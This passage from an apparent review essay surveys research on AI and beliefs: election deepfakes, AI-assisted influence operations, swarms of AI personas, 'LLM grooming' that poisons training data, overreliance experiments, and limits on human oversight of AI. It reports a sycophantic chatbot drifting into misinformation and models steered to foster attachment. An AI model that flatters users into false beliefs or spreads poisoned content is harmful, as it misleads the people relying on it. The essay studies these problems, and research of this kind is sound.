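The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested a similar argument on the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world and asked whether each maker meant to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

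"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. The paper also cites a count of known misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by reusing old footage, outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one.

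This is good evidence that deepfakes didn't transform the 2024 elections, but it has two weaknesses. First, WIRED could list only the deepfakes someone had noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this when they say the database may have missing entries. Second, making fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars each becomes expensive in large numbers. At $200 each, 10,000 different videos would cost $2 million. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably answer that making the videos was never the hard part, since they consider distribution the main bottleneck.

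AI-generated ads were far more common two years later, when campaigns spent $187 million promoting them in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That puts the 2024 total at about $62,000 or less, so the multiple partly reflects how little there was before. The $187 million also fits the supply-and-demand argument rather well, because AI may have made the ads nearly free to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to get them seen.

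It is much less clear whether the ads worked. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them, and Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the party then suffered heavy losses. The Democrat James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being among the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes. But these losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, because nobody knows how the races would have gone without them.

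Counting deceptive items may also be the wrong way to judge AI's role. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, along with Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers. They found that deception was neither the main reason people used AI for propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an example from Indonesia. The 2024 campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of many human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons that made him look likable but contained no claims for fact-checkers to correct.

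### What influence operations have done with AI

The best measurements of an AI-assisted influence operation come from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete archive of the site before its exposure and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until September 20, the operators copied stories from other sites almost word for word. From then on, they had a language model rewrite them. They mistakenly left the model's notes in some published articles, including a note that the text favored Republicans and Trump.

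After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues then gave 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Articles from both periods persuaded readers, with no significant difference, and readers found the site equally credible. The researchers couldn't rule out that something else at the site had changed at the same time.

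The study confirms that AI can increase supply without lowering quality, which is consistent with Simon and colleagues' argument. It doesn't show how many people read the extra articles. Most of those articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The stories that spread were about a dozen carefully crafted fabrications, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that story on social media.

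More recent evidence comes largely from OpenAI, which bans accounts that take part in influence operations and publishes reports about them. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it described groups that mostly added AI to what they were already doing, and that increasingly used several companies' models. Three operations from 2026 give an idea of how this has developed:

- **June:** OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts, probably from China, which it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.
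- **August:** OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerned accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The AI wrote social media posts that sent people to the institute's website, but not the website itself, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI judged that the audience was limited, Cyber Security News reported.
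- **October:** Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and write their copy. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them, as Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, recounts.

The Burke Institute fits the supply-and-demand argument, since plenty of AI-written promotion found few readers. The Iranian operation fits less well. Simon and colleagues were reassured that most people read mainstream outlets, and thought publishers would keep AI's accidental errors out of the news. In this case, mainstream outlets carried the fabrications, so the operatives got an audience without building or buying one. Still, nobody has shown that these stories changed what readers believed.

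A developer such as OpenAI also can't see what people do with a competitor's models or with models they run on their own computers, so its reports miss that activity. Influence operations may be getting more common. The head of investigations at Alethea, a disinformation detection firm, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services.

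### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about a kind of operation that would get around the distribution bottleneck. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep persistent identities and memories,
2. pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
3. adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
4. need little human oversight, and
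5. can work across several platforms.

Older botnets repeated one message from many accounts, which made them fairly easy to spot. A swarm's personas could each have their own slang, posting hours and opinions about football. They could spend months in a parents' group or a veterans' forum before bringing up politics, and by then the other members would know them. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever did best.

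Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect the main harm to be a false impression of agreement. People judge what is true partly by what others seem to think, which is sensible as long as the others have made up their own minds. If one operator runs 40 of the 60 accounts in a discussion, a newcomer who takes them for separate people will count the same opinion 40 times, even if none of the posts contains a false statement.

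They also describe "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web with text meant for the crawlers that collect training data. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to do this already. It copies articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. This adds a step between producer and audience, because people receive the message later, from a chatbot, with no sign of where it came from.

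A swarm's posts need not be false, so the proposed defense is to look for accounts that coordinate in statistically unlikely ways, whatever they post. Platforms would also not have to decide what is true. But the researchers expect attackers to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, some of which look coordinated themselves.

Malicious AI swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The researchers expect hybrid operations to come first, in which people supply the strategy, local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume, translation and variation. The accounts in OpenAI's June report, with their invented personas and automated logins, look like an early version of these hybrids.

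Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues studied Mali and Ethiopia, the sort of places on which Simon and colleagues had little evidence. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in the 38 African countries that one survey covered. This should limit the damage to some extent, but the people who are online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, and what they read can reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth. By then, the clues that a claim was synthetic may be gone, and an online correction may never reach the people who heard it.

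AI experts as a group rate the danger much higher than Simon and colleagues do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated false information among the five most severe risks for the next five years, assuming no new countermeasures. The ratings are opinions, and Simon and colleagues offer one reason to discount them: people tend to assume that others are more gullible than they are themselves.

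On the evidence up to late 2026, Simon and colleagues were mostly right about public content. AI has made propaganda cheaper and more plentiful, but no one has measured a large effect on what voters believe. Distribution seems to limit propaganda less than it did in 2023, though, because operators can now place stories in real newspapers and run personas that build their own following.

### Private conversations

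All of this research assumes a message that many people can see. Fact-checkers need a claim that circulates, and researchers who measure exposure need something to count. A conversation with a chatbot provides neither. The parent in the vaccine case read replies written in response to that parent's own screenshots and worries. Nobody else will read those replies, and perhaps none was false. There was no producer with an agenda, and a search for coordinated accounts would find nothing, because the chatbot was openly a chatbot talking to one person.

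The supply-and-demand argument also applies differently here. A propagandist has to reach people and compete for their attention on social media, but the parent chose to ask the chatbot and kept talking to it for six weeks. Demand still matters, since a user who wants reassurance will ask leading questions. But Simon and colleagues were thinking of committed partisans who go looking for misinformation, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can gradually supply it to someone who began with an honest question.

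Simon and colleagues explicitly set aside the mistakes that chatbots make for well-meaning users, partly because these varied so much between models. They also saw no clear way for such mistakes to become a significant risk to society. In a footnote, they raised the possibility that chatbots posing as real people could form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation, but they called this "entirely speculative at the moment" and didn't discuss it further. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise left chatbots' wrong answers to voters' genuine questions out of their analysis of deceptive content because they counted these as non-deceptive, though they warned that users rely too much on such answers.

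Others in the field have since started to study chatbots directly. Ahmed describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Popular chatbots consistently disputed common falsehoods about elections, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Other researchers run persuasion experiments in which people talk with a model.

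This work answers part of the objection, because researchers can script conversations or recruit people to have them. But these methods don't show what real users talk about over several months. Wack and colleagues could download the whole of DC Weekly because its operators had published it. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its company's logs, which are private for good reasons.

### What ethics researchers warned about in 2021

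AI ethics researchers were writing about misleading machine text before most people had used a chatbot. In March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" at FAccT. Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of large language models and the biases in their training data. One of its examples is GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI gathered by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

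Bender and colleagues argued that when we read a sentence, we assume someone meant something by it and use what we know about that person to interpret it. A language model, in their account, strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no meaning behind them. Readers supply the meaning themselves without noticing, so they may trust a fluent sentence for reasons that would make sense only if a person had written it.

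Bender and colleagues described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A clumsy translation might have made someone suspicious, but this one was fluent. They also warned that extremists could fill message boards with machine-written posts so that a potential recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people. This is much the same danger as the swarm's false consensus, which disinformation researchers described in detail about four years later.

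The claim that language models have no access to meaning, whether or not it is true, doesn't explain sycophancy very well. The vaccine chatbot gave the right answer on the first day and went wrong later because it adjusted to the person it was talking to. In early 2021, few people had talked to a language model for long enough to see this happen.

In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, came closer in "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models". They sorted 21 risks into six areas, three of which bear on beliefs. "Misinformation harms" occur when a model produces false information, such as bad medical or legal advice, without anyone intending it. They include a gradual loss of trust in shared information. "Malicious uses" include cheaper disinformation. "Human-computer interaction harms" come from conversation itself. People who think of a chatbot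 as human-like may rely on it too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private, and this trust can be used to manipulate them.

Weidinger and colleagues also pointed out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people learn to depend on it. A user who asks the better model 1,000 questions will get about ten wrong answers and will probably act on most of them. The worse model would give about 500 wrong answers, but hardly anyone would keep using it for that many questions.

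Ethics researchers had named most of what goes wrong in the vaccine case a year before ChatGPT came out. But a taxonomy can't show how often a harm occurs or how bad it gets, and ethics researchers' most developed tools were for other harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and found that the field mainly studies the social effects of deployed AI, especially bias, fairness and harm to people. Their list of 60 specific risks in this literature includes "AI-driven polarization" and "emotional over-reliance on AI", so the field did consider epistemic harms, though they weren't its main focus.

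### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. She described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe someone less because of prejudice, as when a doctor takes a woman's report of pain less seriously than a man's. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks a concept for it. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman who had suffered it had trouble saying what was wrong.

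*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends this to language models and image generators in four ways. A model trained on prejudiced text can repeat a false account of a group so often that people believe the group even less. Someone can also use a model to fabricate evidence against a group. A model may lack the background to understand what people from some cultures tell it, and so describe their lives incorrectly. Finally, people may get worse information because of the language they ask in.

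The vaccine chatbot can illustrate the last of these. A parent who writes in English might get a firm answer with links to pediatric guidelines, while a parent who writes in Amharic gets a vague one because the model was trained on much less medical text in that language. Disinformation researchers probably wouldn't look for this difference because the second parent hasn't encountered propaganda, and safety researchers probably wouldn't because the model may do very well on a safety test in English.

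Epistemic injustice also concerns more than accuracy, since it explains why it matters who gets doubted and whose account becomes the standard one, even when the average user is well informed. But it is easier to argue that such a wrong exists than to measure it. A lack of shared concepts, for example, doesn't show up in error counts, because whoever writes the correct answers may lack the concepts too.

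### Harms that fall on everyone alike

Audits, the best-known way AI ethics researchers measure harm, compare how a system treats different groups. They work well for detecting discrimination but much less well for detecting harms that affect everybody.

Suppose an auditor tests whether two chatbots give in to users who are wrong, with 1,000 conversations in English and 1,000 in Spanish for each:

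| Chatbot | Gives in, English | Gives in, Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 50 |

An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would pass chatbot A and flag chatbot B, whose error rate is twice as high for Spanish speakers as for English speakers. Yet speakers of both languages would be better off with B. Ethics researchers know this problem well, and a careful auditor would report the error rates along with the gap. Cases with no error rate to report are harder. If everyone who uses an assistant for two years gets a little worse at checking sources, comparing groups of users will not reveal the decline. Reviewing the assistant's answers will not reveal it either, because they may all be correct.

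Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions rely on the same model and so share its errors, deals with a harm of this kind. Most of this work concerns decisions about people. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, only about 10 of 10,000 qualified applicants will be rejected by all three. That number rises to 1,000 if the employers all use the same screening software. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and if the 1,000 people come evenly from every group, an audit for discrimination would not detect the problem.

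The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose each of the five members of the hospital drug committee independently misjudges a drug 10% of the time. A majority is wrong only if at least three members make the mistake together, which happens about 0.9% of the time. If all five instead follow one assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, each member errs half as often, but the committee is wrong 5% of the time, almost six times as often as before. The assistant would need an error rate below 0.9% to do as well as the independent members.

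Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a result of this kind for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). When competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment. Each firm still has a good reason to adopt the algorithm, so the market doesn't correct the problem.

These examples assume that errors are either fully independent or identical, and real cases fall in between. Committee members have often read the same textbooks, and different companies' models may share some of their errors, which researchers can measure. The benefit of a better assistant also depends on the task. If the members were wrong 40% of the time on their own, a majority would be wrong about 32% of the time, so an assistant with a 5% error rate would be a great improvement even if everyone used it.

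Other ethics researchers have tried to broaden what evaluators test. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed testing generative AI at three levels: what the model produces, how people interact with it, and how it affects society once many people use it. This would cover both the parent and the committee, and it answers the complaint that the field only compares groups. But outside researchers need little more than an account to test what a model produces, while the other two levels require participants, time and records of use. To study the drug committee, they would have to know which assistant each member consulted before the meeting and what answers they got, which a hospital has little reason to record.

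## What does human-computer interaction research cover, and where does it stop?

In the vaccine case, HCI researchers could show how six weeks of conversation affected the parent, as well as what the chatbot wrote. Since the cockpit studies that Parasuraman and Riley reviewed, much HCI research has been about whether people rely on machines when they should, and only then.

### How to measure overreliance

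People sometimes follow a machine's suggestion over their own better judgment or other evidence, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It is one cause of overreliance, as is time pressure. The usual goal is calibrated trust, or trusting a system about as much as its reliability on that kind of question warrants. Someone with calibrated trust in a chatbot might follow its recipes without checking them but verify what it says about drug doses.

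A person's final answer doesn't reveal much about how far they relied on an AI's advice. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the AI or may have reached the diagnosis alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that researchers know what the person would have answered before seeing the advice. To find out, researchers usually have participants answer, see the AI's advice, which is sometimes wrong, and answer again. This resembles the "judge-advisor" setup, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as common in older research on how people use advice from other people.

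In one such experiment, from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched, so the AI's advice must have caused nearly all of the changes.

Suppose a participant judges whether 100 statements about medicines are true. The participant's first answers are right 70 times, and the AI is right 80 times.

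| Participant's first answer | AI's advice | Statements | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, so the AI seems to have helped. To measure reliance, researchers look at the 38 statements on which the participant and the AI first disagreed. The participant switched to the AI's answer on 24 of these, 16 times rightly and 8 times wrongly, for a "switch fraction" of 63%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two more specific rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the participant accepted good advice after a wrong first answer, here in 16 of 24 such cases, or 67%. Relative self-reliance is how often the participant kept a right answer despite bad advice, here in 6 of 14 cases, or 43%. The participant gave up the right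 answer in the other 8, so the overreliance rate is 57%.

Some researchers would report a higher rate from the same data, 70% (14 out of 20). They count every final answer that matches wrong advice, including the 6 statements that the person and the AI both got wrong from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three competing views of what counts as overreliance and finds limited research on which is valid. Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

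Less reliance isn't always better, either. Someone who followed the AI every time would score 80% in this example, slightly more than our participant, despite accepting all of its errors. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 94%. Researchers can see how close people come to this by asking them how much they trust each piece of advice and checking whether trust drops when the advice is bad. They can isolate automation bias by giving another group the same bad advice and saying that it came from a person.

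### Do people decide better with AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. Our participant likewise scored 78% with an AI that would have scored 80% alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls relative ability the decisive factor.

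Most of these systems were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which is about human oversight of AI, notes that the shortfall did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately. But an update by the team behind the earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the shortfall persists with newer AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a measure of how the AI did alone, and effects varied a lot between experiments, so the size of the shortfall is rather uncertain.

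A simple remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

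When the AI was wrong, participants shown its advice from the start chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, still well below the result without AI, and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. Accuracy over all the questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%).

Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might well reject cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing was also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who don't. The parent in the vaccine case might have been impatient with a chatbot that asked for their own view first.

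### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI can also affect what people think without giving advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

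People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence, but convenience probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, and it carried over to a survey afterward. In the survey, 45% of those whose assistant had favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

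Most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed said so. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluated and built on the ones the AI presented. They still felt like the authors, probably because they were still making choices.

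The result has held up on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A developer could build in such a slant by accident, and it can work without any false statements, so a search for deceptive content wouldn't find it.

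These experiments used assistants with a strong, deliberate bias, so they are better evidence of what a writing assistant could do than of what ordinary ones are doing. The shift in the 2023 survey was fairly small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Jakesch and colleagues measured it soon after a task that took six minutes on average.

### Critical thinking, skill and dependence

Early studies of AI and critical thinking relied mostly on self-reports. For example, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) argues that such studies measure how people see their own thinking rather than how well they think. These studies also can't show whether AI weakens people's thinking or whether people who think less critically use it more.

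Randomized experiments do better on both counts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and then three more without help. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped more of them.

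The comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some in the AI group could have hidden this by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the remaining gap seemed to come from the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

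Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

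AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain faded for students who had the AI write for them. The AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. This result conflicts less with the fraction experiments than it seems to. People get better at fractions by doing them, so an AI that supplies the answers takes away the practice, whereas the students writing essays used the time they saved to read about the topic.

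How easy it is to ask for help also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles used AI more when it was easier to access, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was no longer available.

Less evidence comes from real work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. If AI caused the drop, it could lead to deaths, but the study had no control group, and seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the result.

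The longest trials have been about emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether they used voice or text and which topics they discussed. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

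For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create versions that encouraged a relationship with the user to varying degrees. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet these versions increased people's attachment, including how sad they felt when conversations ended, and slightly increased their reliance, including how much they acted on the AI's advice.

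Both trials mainly measured outcomes such as attachment, loneliness and well-being. Neither was designed to test whether a month with a chatbot made people's beliefs less accurate, the main thing we would want to know about the parent.

### Short studies, replaced models and closed training

Even the long trials involve little time with AI.

| Study | Participants | Time with the AI | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
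| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | about 6 minutes | GPT-3 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 | under 15 minutes | GPT-5 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | up to 35 minutes | GPT-4o |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | about 2.5 hours over four weeks | GPT-4o |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | about 2 to 3.5 hours over four weeks | Llama 3.1 70B |

A software developer could easily spend longer than that with an AI in one day. Newer models had also replaced all of these by the end of 2026. This matters less for findings about people, such as their tendency to accept bad advice, than for findings about how often the advice is bad. But a more capable system may change how people behave, because they have less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right, and its remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

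Most of these studies also used only one interface. The ones on skill used narrow tasks, so it is unclear whether someone who gives up on fraction problems would also stop checking the news. Participants mostly worked alone, and none of these experiments would detect a shared mistake like the hospital drug committee's.

Records of what people do over years could help researchers study long-term effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in a person's practice record were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite competition teams. Such records can't show what caused the difference, and few activities produce a running score of someone's skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning,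 but not at the scale at which people use AI, and that companies' large-scale usage data doesn't show whether anyone is learning.

HCI researchers outside an AI company also can't retrain its closed models, such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues could modify Llama because its developer had released it for anyone to download. Fang and colleagues worked with researchers at OpenAI and adjusted ChatGPT's behavior through its instructions, without retraining it. An HCI researcher who finds that a closed chatbot gives in too easily can recommend a change in post-training, but only the developer can make it.

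### What keeps human studies out of AI safety and ethics

Some safety researchers run these experiments themselves, but most don't. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why by surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17. They recruited mainly among attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance work and 10 normative work such as philosophy.

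The researchers rated, from 0 to 4, how much various barriers had affected them. Lack of time was rated highest at 2.6, followed by funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). Fears about careers and publications averaged only about 1. Uncertainty about methods hindered technical researchers much more than sociotechnical ones (1.9 versus 0.9).

In interviews, one researcher said a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a fully planned study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Some interviewees had advisers who opposed working with human participants. One theoretical researcher avoided such work because she feared colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research". Non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve studies with human participants.

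Technical researchers also valued these studies less. Bo and colleagues described four risks, including people losing skills, and asked how useful human studies and other methods, such as automated benchmarks, would be for each. Sociotechnical researchers favored human studies by an estimated 0.74 points for serious, current harms. The preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.38 points weaker for less serious harms. Respondents saw skill loss as current but less serious, so these estimates imply that technical researchers had almost no preference for human studies of it (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.38 = 0.04). Having no preference seems wrong for skill loss in particular, since a benchmark that tests only the model can't measure whether a person has lost a skill.

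Some of the doubts about human studies are reasonable. Even researchers who favored these studies complained that many were badly designed, and developers may replace a model before a study of it is finished. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make their work look better grounded than it is.

The sample was not representative. It included few people from industry, and those who agreed to an interview probably liked human studies more than most. Bo and colleagues, who all have experience with such studies, think they underestimated the resistance as a result. I would also treat the ratings with caution, because researchers may find it easier to blame a lack of time than a lack of interest.

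The survey still offers some evidence about why safety agendas left out epistemic harms. Researchers in every group said they valued human studies more than their current work reflected, and they mostly blamed practical obstacles. This supports the idea that safety researchers favor problems they can score from a model's answers. The survey can't rule out that they were deferring to other fields, because its list of barriers didn't include a belief that someone else was already doing the work.

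### Why technical safety needs these results

Developers train models partly on human judgments, commonly by having raters compare two answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that the raters share. Suppose raters see a correct answer and a wrong but more persuasive one, and choose the wrong one 55% of the time. Chance could hide this preference in 100 comparisons, but 100,000 would clearly favor the wrong answer.

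The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows another way that ratings can mislead. Relationship-seeking models had an 11-point advantage in first conversations, nearly three times what remained a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long run.

Oversight depends on human judgment too. Someone who reviews an AI's work after reading its answer and explanation is much like the participants in the meal experiment, who did far worse with bad advice than with none. Reviewers may not notice the influence, just as most people who wrote with a biased assistant didn't notice it. They may also become worse at reviewing. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions partly because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code, and developers who used AI fell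 furthest behind those who didn't on questions about finding errors.

Safety researchers can reply that better tools might make up for human weaknesses, and some evidence supports this. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an AI when prompted to reflect on it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which using GPT-4 made high school students worse at math when they worked without it, while a version built to tutor them partly avoided this harm. AutoAnalysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

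The more ambitious reply is that AI can help with the checking, as when two AI systems debate each other. AutoAnalysis is a small test of AI-assisted checking, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a model from a different company or model family checked a larger sample. The agents mostly agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different models may make similar errors, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

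How much this matters depends on how many errors the models share. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and a second model checking it catches nine in ten of its errors, 1% of the answers will be wrong and go undetected. If the second model makes half of the same errors, at least 5% of the answers will be wrong and go undetected. A human judge might catch some of those errors, or might trust the answers more because two models agree. To find out which, researchers would need to run an experiment with human participants, some questions with known answers, and a checking model that is sometimes wrong.

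## How separate are the fields in practice?

Several teams have analyzed large collections of papers to measure how separate AI research fields are, looking at who writes with whom, who discusses whose ideas, and which harms each group studies. Most of this evidence concerns the gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

### Who writes papers with whom

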